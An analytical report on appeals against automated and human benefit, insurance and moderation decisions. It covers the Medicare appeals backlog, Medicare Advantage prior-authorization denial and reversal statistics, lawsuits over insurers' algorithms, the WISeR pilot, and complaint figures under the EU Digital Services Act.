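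Appeals differ from code approval in ways that make ritual review less likely. An engineer has to sign every change or the work stops, whereas an appeals office reviews only contested decisions and can let a queue form. Appellants also bring evidence, argue back and can often go to a higher body if the reviewer has plainly not read the file. Romanchuk and Bondar limit their claim to decisions that are irreversible or have serious consequences if wrong. A benefits agency can reverse a refusal, but the family will still have gone weeks without money.

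The argument that reviewers are drawn to the signal that takes the least effort to use does apply to appeals. A reviewer with 40 minutes has the original decision and the fraud score in front of her, and agreeing with them takes almost no time. The argument applies most directly to staff who approve a program's output before it takes effect, as HMRC's did when they suspended payments based on a travel match. One remedy that Romanchuk and Bondar consider, limiting the volume of decisions to what people can verify, would also suit appeals. An agency could work out how many appeals its reviewers can properly decide and limit its adverse decisions accordingly.

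### The Medicare hearings backlog

Medicare in the 2010s provides the best real test of this arithmetic. Its contractors process about 1.2 billion claims a year, mostly from hospitals, doctors and equipment suppliers, and deny about a tenth. A provider or patient can appeal a denial to one contractor, then to a second, and then to an administrative law judge at the Office of Medicare Hearings and Appeals (OMHA), part of HHS. The law generally gives the judge 90 days to decide.

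Not all of these decisions were automated. Contractors used data analysis to find suspicious claims, but a person then read the medical records for many of the disputed ones. Also, most of the appellants were businesses. But a denial adds the same amount to a judge's workload whether a person or a computer made it.

The volume of appeals rose after Congress turned a trial of private "recovery auditors" into a national programme. These contractors looked for payments that Medicare should not have made and earned between 9% and 12.5% of the amounts they corrected. *Senate Report 114-177* notes that this gave them a financial reason to find such payments. They denied many short hospital stays, arguing that the hospital could have treated the patient as an outpatient. *Medicare Fee-for-Service* (2016), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, counted 140 judge-level appeals about the contractors'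 denials of hospital and other inpatient claims in fiscal year 2010 and 216,271 in 2014. Over the same period, all judge-level appeals rose from 41,733 to 432,534, while OMHA's budget rose by 16%.

The auditors were one of several causes. Medicare also had more patients, several state health agencies began to appeal in bulk, and providers became more willing to appeal. The share of denied hospital and inpatient claims that went to a first appeal rose from 2.5% in 2011 to 5.2% in 2013, so appeals from those claims would have about doubled even if the number of denials had not increased.

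A handful of appellants can move the appeal share a long way. HHS reported that more than 20,000 appellants filed with OMHA in 2015 and that five of them filed over 97,000 appeals, more than the roughly 75,000 that the office could decide in a year. HHS blamed the lack of a filing fee, which made it good business for some companies to appeal everything. (Software that writes appeals may make this just as cheap for everyone else.)

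The yearly figures below come from the HHS primer, HHS's *Medicare Appeals Dashboard FY 2020 Q2* (2020), which the department filed in court, and HHS's table of average processing times. Fiscal years begin in October of the previous year. The third column counts appeals that OMHA decided or dismissed, excluding those removed through the special measures.

| Fiscal year | New appeals | Ordinary disposals | Pending at year-end | Average days to process |
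|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 474,063 | 87,337 | 767,422 | 415 |
| 2015 | 240,360 | 78,881 | 886,418 | 662 |
| 2016 | 184,240 | 87,123 | 675,530 | 877 |
| 2017 | 112,933 | 82,240 | 578,683 | 1,109 |
| 2018 | 62,762 | 92,113 | 417,198 | 1,194 |
| 2019 | 43,887 | 119,848 | 292,517 | 1,372 |

The simple model closely fits the growth of this backlog. From 2012 to 2014, OMHA received about 747,000 more appeals than it disposed of, and it had about 767,000 pending at the end of 2014. HHS estimated in its primer that OMHA would need 11 years to work through its pending appeals even if no more arrived, and dividing the backlog at the end of the 2015 fiscal year by annual capacity gives roughly the same figure.

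The average processing time never came near 11 years, because HHS later removed hundreds of thousands of appeals without a hearing. It peaked at 1,430 days in 2020, nearly 16 times the legal limit, even though the backlog had been shrinking for five years. The average is calculated from the appeals OMHA finishes in a given year, and in 2020 it was still finishing very old ones, so the average is a poor guide to whether an appeals office is recovering. It fell to 137 days in 2023 and 71 in 2024.

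In July 2013, OMHA also began moving patients' own appeals to the front of the queue, on the reasonable view that delay hurts a patient more than a hospital. This did not shorten the queue, but it protected the people least able to wait.

The judges' reviews do not seem to have become a formality. According to GAO, the judges fully reversed the earlier decision in 54% of the cases they decided on the merits in 2014, although 96% of their decisions came late. The Office of Medicare Hearings and Appeals' *Decision Statistics* (2025) implies that appellants won outright in about 36% of merits decisions in 2016, 44% in 2018 and 33% in 2020. The fall after 2014 could mean that the judges were hurrying, or that companies that appealed everything were sending them weaker cases. The judges were independent and usually had to hold a hearing, which probably explains why the pressure on them seems to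 have caused delays rather than cursory reviews.

### What cleared the backlog

Between 2015 and 2019, OMHA removed about 1.12 million appeals from its caseload. Ordinary disposals accounted for 41% of them. Another 34%, about 383,000 appeals, were removed through settlements with hospitals, according to HHS's *Medicare Appeals Dashboard* (2020). In the first and largest settlement, HHS offered to pay 68% of the value of certain denied hospital stays if the hospital dropped all its eligible appeals. A hospital that expected to win less than 68% of the disputed money would gain by accepting, even without counting the years of waiting it would avoid. The settlement was quick, but it paid valid and invalid claims alike and did not determine which denials had been wrong.

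OMHA removed a further 11% of appeals by combining them with others. This may have saved the judges some work, but the number of disputed claims did not fall as fast as the number of appeals.

The 91% drop in new appeals between 2014 and 2019 mattered more than any of this. If appeals had kept arriving at the 2014 rate, OMHA's ordinary disposals in 2019, the highest in the table, would still have left the backlog about 354,000 appeals larger by the end of that year. New appeals against the recovery auditors fell from 47,929 in 2015 to 485 in 2019. HHS and Congress had barred the auditors from reviewing most short hospital stays that began between October 2013 and the end of 2015. HHS also cut the look-back period for some reviews from three years to six months. In the model's terms, the government reduced D and f.

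GAO reports that in March 2013 HHS changed its payment policy in response to the number of hospital denials that appellants were taking to the upper levels of appeal and winning. The change let hospitals bill a rejected inpatient stay as outpatient care. Individual appeals can therefore push an institution to change a rule when there are enough of them and enough succeed. But appeals from the national audit programme had begun to arrive in the 2011 fiscal year, and until the change auditors kept denying claims under the old policy.

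The American Hospital Association, a trade group, sued HHS over the delays in 2014. In *American Hospital Ass'n v. Burwell* (2016), the D.C. Circuit held that the deadlines imposed a clear duty on HHS. It also found that the right to skip a late judge and go to the next level, which had its own backlog, was an inadequate substitute. In November 2018, Judge James Boasberg reinstated an order with yearly targets. HHS had to cut a projected backlog of 426,594 appeals by 19% by the end of the 2019 fiscal year, 49% by 2020, 75% by 2021 and 100% by 2022 (American Hospital Association, 2019).

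These targets almost exactly matched what HHS had already said it would do. HHS's *Medicare Appeals Workload Projections* (2018), which predate the order by some months, imply cuts of 20%, 50%, 75% and 100% on the same dates. HHS assumed that OMHA would dispose of 187,850 appeals a year by 2021, more than double its 2017 output. Congress had by then raised the budget, and HealthLeaders reported in 2018 that OMHA planned to hire about 80 more judges. So the order mainly held HHS to its own plan, although the lawsuit may well have helped produce both the plan and the budget increase.

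HHS met the first three targets, and its *Defendant's Status Report* (2022) reported 52,641 pending appeals at the end of 2021. HHS then told the judge that it could not reach zero by the deadline, and he replaced that target with a 98% cut by March 2023. The *Joint Status Report* (2023) from the American Hospital Association and HHS counted only 663 appeals still pending after more than 90 days. The hospitals credited their lawsuit for the improvement, while HHS credited its own efforts and the money from Congress. By HHS's count, about 58 of the 663 were "big box" appeals, each of which covers at least 30 claims and sometimes thousands. The hospitals objected that the real backlog could be much larger, because HHS could not readily say how many claims most of the big-box appeals contained.

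### Deciding many claims from a sample

Some Medicare appeals repeated the same dispute. A patient who rents oxygen equipment for a year can generate 12 monthly claims. One contractor told GAO that once Medicare denies the first claim, it denies the rest, and the supplier has to appeal each one. Winning the first appeal generally did not settle the others, even when the patient's condition had not changed. Some contractors had started to apply a successful ruling to related appeals they were handling, but they could not do so for appeals at another level.

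In July 2014 OMHA began piloting statistical sampling to save time on large groups of claims. A judge decides a random sample of an appellant's claims and applies the result to the rest. Suppose a supplier has 1,000 denied claims worth $1,000 each. The judge reads 100 of them and finds 60 payable, so Medicare pays 60% of the total, or $600,000. At two hours a claim, this takes 200 hours instead of 2,000. The true share of payable claims is probably within about nine percentage points of 60%, so the supplier might receive about $90,000 too much or too little.

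The pilot made almost no difference to the backlog. An appellant needed at least 250 disputed claims to qualify, and the Office of Medicare Hearings and Appeals (OMHA) *Statistical Sampling Fact Sheet* says participation was voluntary. By August 2015, only one appellant had agreed to take part. That appellant had 405 appeals pending, about 40% of what one judge decides in a year, while OMHA had more than 800,000 waiting.

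Sampling also depends on one appellant holding many claims, so that overpayments on some offset underpayments on others. Suppose a thousand families have each lost a benefit, and a reviewer reads 100 of their files and finds that 60 families were eligible. Paying every family 60% of its benefit would underpay the eligible families and overpay the rest. The agency would still learn from the sample that most of its refusals were wrong, at a tenth of the cost of reading every file.

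## Who appeals: evidence from US health insurance

The appeals an agency receives are a poor substitute for a random sample of its refusals, because people choose whether to appeal. American health insurers, for example, refuse millions of requests for care each year. People appeal only a small fraction of these refusals, and insurers reverse most of those appealed.

### How a Medicare Advantage appeal works

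Under prior authorization, a doctor has to get the insurer's approval before providing a service, or the insurer may not pay for it. Insurers use it heavily in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare. Traditional Medicare requires it for only a few services. The government pays each Medicare Advantage plan a fixed monthly amount per member, so the plan keeps more of the money when its members use less care.

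Suppose a woman of 80 breaks her hip, and her hospital asks her plan to approve a move to a skilled nursing facility, which provides nursing and rehabilitation after a hospital stay. If the plan refuses, she or her doctor can ask it to reconsider. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Medicare Advantage Denied Millions of Prior Authorizations Last Year* (2026), the plan then has 30 days to answer, or 72 hours if waiting would jeopardise her health. If it upholds its refusal, it must send the case to an independent reviewer outside the company, even if she does nothing more. The Medicare judges whose backlog grew so large in the 2010s sit above that reviewer.

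She therefore has to appeal only once to get an outside opinion. But if she accepts the first refusal, the plan does not have to show it to anyone.

### What insurers report

The fullest count comes from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by KFF, a health policy research organisation. KFF used data that insurers must send to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. Insurers decided 52.8 million requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million (7.7%) in whole or in part. A partial denial might approve 10 of 14 requested therapy sessions. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials in whole or in part. Patients and doctors therefore appealed roughly 470,000 denials, won about 380,000 of those appeals at least in part, and left about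 3.6 million denials unappealed.

Rates of denial, appeal and reversal vary widely among insurers. Members of Kaiser's plans appealed 1.6% of denials, and members of CVS's plans appealed 19.9%. Kaiser overturned 51% of appealed denials, and Centene overturned 95.5%. UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests and Elevance 4.2%, but UnitedHealth received one request per member while Elevance received three. Both companies therefore denied about 13 requests for every 100 members, so comparing only their denial rates would mislead a patient. The data do not include which services insurers denied, or why, because CMS collects only totals for each contract, and a contract usually covers several plans.

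KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (August 2026) covers 2025 and adds two markets: Medicaid managed care, in which private insurers cover people on low incomes for the states, and the federal Marketplace, where people buy their own insurance. The figures are for standard (non-urgent) requests.

| Market, 2025 | Requests denied | Appealed denials overturned |
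|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% |
| Federal Marketplace | 18% | 43% |

These figures come from the websites of 14 large insurers, which had to publish percentages but not the underlying counts, so readers cannot work out how many people appealed. An insurer that reports a success rate of 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none. KFF weighted its averages by membership, which gives UnitedHealth more weight than weighting by number of requests would. This weighting probably explains part of the difference from the 2024 figures, so the drop from 80.7% to 67% is poor evidence that Medicare Advantage insurers have become stricter on appeal.

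The gap between the markets may be partly due to automatic outside review of upheld denials, which neither Medicaid managed care nor the Marketplace has. According to KFF, the Inspector General of HHS has suggested that the prospect of outside review leads Medicare Advantage plans to review their own denials more carefully. But the three markets also cover people of different ages with different illnesses, and nobody has separated these effects.

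### One month of nursing admissions

HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers the kind of request that the woman with the broken hip would make, for admission to a skilled nursing facility. It uses requests from June 2024 at 19 insurers, which together had 86% of Medicare Advantage members. The insurers denied 12% of the requests, with individual rates from 0.4% to 23%. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers overturned 95% of the appealed denials.

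Half of the requests went through naviHealth, a UnitedHealth-owned contractor that also works for other insurers. NaviHealth denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers' own staff and 9% for other contractors, and insurers overturned 97% of its appealed denials. UnitedHealth overturned 99.7% of its appealed denials, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. The initial denial rate was 40% for people who already lived in a nursing home and 11% for others.

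People who won their appeals still lost time waiting for a decision. Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care*, by an advocacy group that helps people with appeals, gives an average wait of about six days, with 17% of appellants waiting ten days or more. Most appellants would have spent that time in a hospital bed, and many plans charge members for each day there.

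### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The 95% is the share of appealed denials that insurers reversed. It does not measure the share of all denials that were wrong, because 82% of denials were never appealed.

Let a be the appeal share and r the reversal rate, and assume that appeals are decided correctly, so that every overturned denial was wrong and every upheld one was right. Then a × r of all denials were certainly wrong. The unappealed denials, 1 − a of the total, could all have been right or all have been wrong. So the true share of wrong denials lies between

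- a minimum of a × r, if no unappealed denial was wrong, and
- a maximum of a × r + (1 − a), if all of them were.

In KFF's 2024 data, 11.5% of denials were appealed, and 80.7% of those were overturned. If the appeals were decided correctly, at least 9.3% of all denials were wrong. The share could be as high as 97.8% if every denial that nobody appealed was also wrong. Insurers could therefore have wrongly denied anywhere from about 380,000 to about 4 million requests.

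The same calculation works for the Inspector General's figures. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* covers two more intensive kinds of care after a hospital stay, inpatient rehabilitation and care in long-term care hospitals. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) gives the appeal shares for both.

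| Requests | Denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials overturned | Wrong denials, as a share of all denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% to 97.8% |
| Skilled nursing, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation, June 2024 | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% to 82% |
| Long-term care hospitals, June 2024 | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% to 77% |

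Reversal rates for the three kinds of post-hospital care range from 36% to 95%, but the minimum share of denials that were wrong is similar for all three. The ranking changes when wrong denials are counted as a share of all requests. At least 8 in 100 patients whose doctors requested a long-term care hospital were wrongly denied, compared with at least 2 in 100 for skilled nursing. The press mostly reported the 95%, but on these figures long-term care hospitals, which had the lowest reversal rate, had about four times as many proven wrong denials per request as skilled nursing.

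The true value within each range depends on who appeals. The table below shows three invented insurers, each of which denies 1,000 requests and receives 111 appeals, of which 90 succeed. All three would report an appeal share of 11% and a reversal rate of 81%, almost exactly the national figures.

| Wrong denials out of 1,000 | Wrong denials that patients appeal | Correct denials that patients appeal |
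|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 of 100 (90%) | 21 of 900 (2%) |
| 300 | 90 of 300 (30%) | 21 of 700 (3%) |
| 900 | 90 of 900 (10%) | 21 of 100 (21%) |

The last insurer seems unlikely, because its patients would have to be twice as willing to appeal a correct denial as a wrong one. If people with wrong denials are at least as likely to appeal as people with correct ones, errors are no more common among unappealed denials than among appealed ones, so the share of all denials that are wrong can be no higher than the reversal rate. The national range for that share then narrows to between 9.3% and 80.7%.

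Doctors can often tell a strong case from a weak one, which supports the assumption that the strongest cases are appealed first. The Inspector General's data are consistent with it, since appeals succeeded more often for the kinds of care where fewer were filed. Traditional Medicare's figures for 2022 fit less well. Patients and providers appealed 1.5% of denials for medical equipment and won 64% of those appeals, compared with 20% and 26% for ambulance transport. But for hospital outpatient services, they appealed only 7% of denials and won 22% of the appeals. Other things also affect who appeals. In Cook County, the owners of expensive homes appealed most, and in health care the patients who most need treatment may be the least able to argue for it.

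### Missing paperwork and tactical reversals

Insurers dispute the assumption behind the range, which is that an overturned denial was wrong. AHIP, the insurers' trade group, said that the Inspector General had ignored the reasons for the denials, and that the figures therefore mixed clinical judgements with administrative problems such as missing documents (Connole, 2026, *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency*). AHIP said that insurers often reverse a denial because the doctor's office has sent something it left out the first time.

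Medicare runs a separate programme of reviews for home health care, and Home Health Line reported that providers there overturned 51.6% of denied claims at the first appeal in 2024. The most common reason was that they had sent new documents. In such cases the patient was entitled to the care all along, but the reviewer who refused it may have had no way of knowing. A better request form or a phone call before the denial might fix this, and an insurer could cut its reversal rate sharply without changing its medical criteria.

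But an insurer's statement that documents were missing is not always reliable. For an earlier report, HHS OIG (2022), the Inspector General's reviewers read sampled case files and found that insurers had refused some requests for lack of documentation when the file already contained sufficient records. Insurers had also asked for unnecessary documents and applied clinical criteria that are not in Medicare's rules.

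KFF suggests that insurers may also reverse denials to protect their plans' star ratings, which Medicare publishes to help people choose a plan. A plan's rating suffers if the insurer upholds a denial and the independent reviewer disagrees. An insurer that expects few appeals might therefore deny freely and reverse the denial whenever someone appeals. It could even reverse some correct denials because it doesn't want to defend them, in which case the true minimum would be below 9.3%.

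Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, told Connole that insurers should have to explain each reversal. Those explanations would distinguish denials caused by missing paperwork from those caused by bad judgement, but only in the appealed cases, not the other 3.6 million.

Reviewing a random sample of unappealed denials would give a better estimate of how many denials were wrong. Suppose independent clinicians read 1,000 randomly chosen denials from 2024 that nobody had appealed, and found 300 of them wrong. The estimated share of wrong denials among all unappealed ones would be 30%, give or take 3 percentage points. Multiplying 30% by the unappealed share of 88.5% and adding the 9.3% of denials already known to be wrong gives an estimate of about 36% for all denials. The range of possible values would narrow from 88 percentage points to about 5. The clinicians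 could also record whether each error came from a missing document, a misread file or an improper rule, and whether the patient had gone without care.

In the 2022 report, reviewers found that 18% of the payment requests that insurers had denied met the rules, and that most of these denials were caused by human error in processing claims. The requests were for care that patients had already received, so the figure does not apply to prior authorization. LeadingAge, a group of care providers that had asked for the June study, says in *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* that the Inspector General now plans an in-depth review of sampled case files on post-hospital care.

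### Why people accept a denial

Appealing takes energy, and people have little of it when they most need care. Yaver told Connole that older patients with cognitive decline have difficulty appealing, and that relatives who take over may be doing so for the first time, during a family crisis. The Medicare Rights Center hears from people who do not know how to begin, cannot wait for an answer, or face several denials at once. Nearly a third of calls to its helpline are about denials.

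Giving up can also be sensible. The woman with the broken hip can accept physiotherapy at home today, or stay in hospital for about another week hoping for something better. If her family can afford it, they can pay for the nursing facility themselves. Most patients also don't know that their chances of winning an appeal are good, and an insurer has little reason to mention it in the denial letter.

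Insurers can save money by denying too much care when few patients appeal. An average skilled nursing stay cost traditional Medicare about $16,000 in 2023. Patients appeal about 18% of denials and win 95% of those appeals, so a plan ends up paying for about 17% of the stays it denies. At that price, the average denial saves the plan about $13,300, less the cost of handling appeals and of any home care it covers instead. If everyone appealed and the reversal rate stayed the same, that saving would fall to $800.

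When few denials are appealed, an insurer has a financial reason to deny valid requests. Reversals do little to remove that reason, because a reversal costs the insurer hardly more than approving the request would have. To cancel the gain from these denials, the insurer would have to lose about $78,000 on every reversal, almost five times the price of the stay. The star ratings do not impose such a penalty, because an insurer can avoid the independent reviewer by conceding the appeal.

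For-profit insurers denied 13% of skilled nursing requests and non-profit ones 8%. This is consistent with insurers acting on a financial incentive to deny care, but it doesn't prove that they do, because the two groups may also have different patients and hospitals. Insurers point to changes since the data were collected. According to Better Medicare Alliance (2026), an industry-backed group, health plans have voluntarily dropped about 6.5 million prior authorizations since 2024, including more than 15% of those in Medicare Advantage. A company that profits from every denial would have little reason to do this, unless it mostly dropped requirements for services it nearly always approved. AHIP adds that prior authorization limits waste. In 2018 the Inspector General estimated that Medicare had paid $5.7 billion for inpatient rehabilitation that patients did not need.

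### Which denials involved AI

Neither of KFF's datasets identifies which decisions software made or influenced. A bill before Congress, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, would require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they approve or deny using technology such as AI. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that 84% of commercial insurers use AI tools, but insurers have consistently said they do not use them to deny prior authorization requests.

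The Inspector General's study comes closer, because it names naviHealth, which LeadingAge says uses an algorithm to decide on admissions and lengths of stay. But it does not record what the algorithm recommended for any patient. NaviHealth issued a little under 60% of the denials. If patients appealed its denials about as often as the rest, insurers must have overturned about 92% of the other appealed denials, compared with 97% of naviHealth's. Most of the cause of these high reversal rates therefore seems to also affect reviewers who did not use naviHealth's algorithm.

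Two families sued UnitedHealth over the algorithm, nH Predict, in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023 (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*). The advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, a harsh critic of insurers, describes the case. The tool compares a patient with about six million others in a database and predicts how many days of care the patient should need. Gene Lokken, who was 91, had broken his leg and ankle, and UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days. The complaint alleges that the company knew that about 90% of appeals against these denials succeeded and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

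The plaintiffs call the 90% an "error rate", and people have repeated this on social media. This is the most extreme case of the mistake described above. If the complaint's figures are right, the true share of wrong denials could be anything from 0.2% to 99.98%. The Inspector General's study cannot establish the true share, because it covers admission to a facility, while the lawsuit is about when to stop paying for patients already there.

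No court has ruled on whether the allegations are true. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim allowed the families to pursue their claim that UnitedHealth broke promises in its contracts about how it would make coverage decisions. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over information about how it built nH Predict and whether it intended the tool to replace doctors. The case then moved towards a decision on whether the families can represent a larger class of patients, and UnitedHealth has filed a new answer contesting the suit. Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a similar case.

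The lawsuit over Cigna's PxDx system concerns bills for care that patients have already received. The plaintiffs allege that the system let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second, a speed that remains unproven. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that on October 30, 2026, the plaintiffs asked a federal court in California to let them sue on behalf of a class of 3 million people, arguing that a class action is the only realistic way to handle the case. If the court certifies the class and the plaintiffs win, people who never appealed could also benefit.

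### Medicare's own experiment

In January 2026, traditional Medicare began testing AI-assisted prior authorization in six states for services that CMS considers prone to fraud or overuse, such as steroid injections for back pain. The pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), should be the easiest place to study appeals against AI-assisted decisions, because technology companies handle all the requests, but so far it has produced almost no data on appeals. In June 2026, members of the House of Representatives asked CMS for the appeal rate in each state. *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*, published by Becker's, quotes their complaint that the agency had released no comprehensive figures.

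Appealing is also harder than in Medicare Advantage. The right of appeal begins only when Medicare denies a claim for payment, according to a GAO legal opinion that Congress.wiki (2026) reproduces from the Senate record. A doctor whose request fails must therefore treat the patient anyway, bill Medicare and wait for a denial before appealing. Doctors who won't risk going unpaid can resubmit the request as often as they like, but their patients may never reach the appeals system.

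The companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves through their denials, much as the recovery auditors did. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a clinician must review every denial, CMS audits the decisions, and a company earns nothing for a denial that a doctor later overturns by resubmitting or appealing. The company also bears the cost of handling resubmissions, which gives it some reason to decide correctly the first time. But it keeps its fee for a wrong denial that nobody challenges. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* reports that CMS's own actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

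Most of what is known about the early months comes from records that EFF, a digital-rights group, obtained by suing CMS. Two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. By contrast, Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* reports that the company in Texas approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% after a physician's review, so many outcomes changed before anyone had to appeal.

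Hanson reported in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* that CMS warned four of the six companies about their performance between January and March. It told Virtix that its "denial patterns" raised questions and that some of its decision letters were blank or incomplete. It had learned that Zyter, the contractor for Arizona, had sent no decision letters. Patients who don't receive a letter may not know there is a decision to challenge. Zyter replied that it had joined late and that the faults were technical and had not affected clinical reviews. Genzeon, in New Jersey, took full responsibility for a backlog of 459 letters and said it had fixed most of the causes.

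It is also unclear how much the AI decides. Humata, the contractor for Oklahoma, says its software approves most requests immediately and a physician and a nurse review the rest. Some doctors suspect that AI errors caused denials that misstate their notes. One radiologist told Tahir that a denial cited a patient's numbness, although he had recorded four times that the patient had none. Humata's chief executive said he had not heard of any such errors. In Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*, an engineer at one of the companies said the software differs little from the text-analysis tools insurers have used for decades.

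The pilot has already reduced use of the services it covers. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, who compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country. In the first half of 2026, steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the other states, and the other services in the pilot fell by 19.5%. Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Doctors may have stopped requesting some of it, and counts of denials and appeals would not include those patients.

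## Mass appeals on social media platforms in the European Union

Since February 2024, an EU law called the Digital Services Act (DSA) has required platforms to hear complaints from users when they remove or hide a post or close an account. Software makes many of these decisions. TikTok alone handled 15.4 million complaints from EU users in the second half of 2025, according to Maynard in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which compiles the platforms' own reports. By comparison, patients and doctors appealed about 470,000 Medicare Advantage denials in all of 2024. The DSA also requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess the risks of their moderation systems every year. The law's supporters hope that the complaints will show platforms what to fix.

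### From a closed account to a court

If Instagram closes a small shop's account for selling counterfeits, it must send the owner a statement of reasons that explains the decision, names the rule she supposedly broke and discloses any use of automation. The Journal's *Social media platforms failing to remove reported fraud content* describes such a case in Italy, in which the shop seems to have sold authentic goods. The duty to give reasons also covers less visible measures. Eder (2024) notes in *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* that users can challenge a platform for showing a post to fewer people or for hiding it without telling the user.

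The owner can then make an internal complaint to Instagram, which must reverse its decision without undue delay if the complaint shows that she broke no rule.

If that fails, she can go to an out-of-court dispute body, an organisation that a national regulator has certified as independent and expert. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists nine of them. She usually pays little or nothing, and Instagram covers the fees if she wins. But the ruling does not bind Instagram, which only has to engage with the body in good faith. She has to go to a national court for a binding order, and she may do so at any time.

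People who reported a post that the platform left up can use the same routes. Complaint statistics therefore include complaints both from people who want something restored and from people who want something removed.

### Complaints that software may not decide alone

A platform may use software to remove a post without any human involvement, but qualified staff must supervise its decision on a complaint about the removal. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires this supervision and prohibits platforms from deciding complaints "solely on the basis of automated means".

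Article 20's supervision requirement is loose, since it does not require a person to read each complaint or spend a minimum time on it. If TikTok's staff spent three minutes on each of its 15.4 million complaints, and each person had 120 hours a month for the work, TikTok would need about 1,070 people. At two hours a complaint, the time allowed for a benefits appeal in the earlier example, it would need nearly 43,000. Three minutes may be plenty to review a short video, but it is not much for a closed account with years of posts.

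In January 2026, Arimont, a member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission how it enforces the rule (*Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, 2026). He cited *Rights Without Reach* (2025) by HateAid, a German group that supports targets of online abuse. For that report, HateAid flagged illegal posts to platforms and pursued the available remedies when the posts stayed up. The platforms eventually removed 57% of the posts. HateAid won 24% of its internal complaints in 2024 but only 7.2% in 2025, and it often waited more than 90 or 180 days for a decision. HateAid may have reported harder cases in 2025, so the fall does not prove that software had taken over deciding complaints. But complainants who are refused have little way of telling whether anyone read their complaints.

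### Setting the volumes side by side

Platforms send a copy of each statement of reasons, without personal data, to the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*. Over the latest 180 days, 365 platforms submitted 3.71 billion statements and marked 42% of the decisions as fully automated. The total includes statements from online shops, and two of the three most common grounds concern products and consumer information, so it is a poor basis for estimating how many people appeal against the removal of a post.

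According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms have received 165 million internal appeals since the Act began to apply and reversed their decisions in 30% of them, or almost 50 million. Its figures for outside review cover only the first half of 2025, when dispute bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

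A closer comparison is possible for the second half of 2025. For *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected every statement that eight large social media platforms sent to the database in those six months. Maynard's complaint figures cover the same months but also include shops and other large services.

| July to December 2025 | Number | Went against the platform | Services covered |
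|---|---|---|---|
| Statements of reasons | 630 million | – | Eight social media platforms |
| Internal complaints with a reported outcome | 45.3 million | 39.1% | All very large platforms that gave outcomes |
| Outside disputes submitted | 14,989 | – | All very large platforms |
| Outside disputes decided | 7,770 | 85.5% | All very large platforms |

Platforms decided about 3,000 internal complaints for every dispute that users submitted to an outside body. The table leaves out 17.8 million complaints to Google Search because Google did not report their outcomes.

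All these figures come from the platforms, and they often conflict. Trujillo and colleagues compared the database with the reports that each platform must publish twice a year. The database contains about 625 million actions that the eight platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their terms, while their reports add up to about 794 million. X reported 20.9 million such actions but sent none of them to the database. X may still have notified the users, since that is a separate duty, but nobody can check this from the database. Facebook and Instagram also described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated.

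The appeal share therefore depends on which count of decisions one believes.

| July to December 2025 | Complaints | Reversed | Complaints per 100 statements in the database | Complaints per 100 own-initiative actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% | 9.1 | 6.0 |
| YouTube, including advertisements | 7.0 million | 9.6% | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| Snapchat | 0.13 million | 11.8% | 5.3 | 0.7 |

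The shares are also slightly too high, because some of the complaints are about posts that the platform left up.

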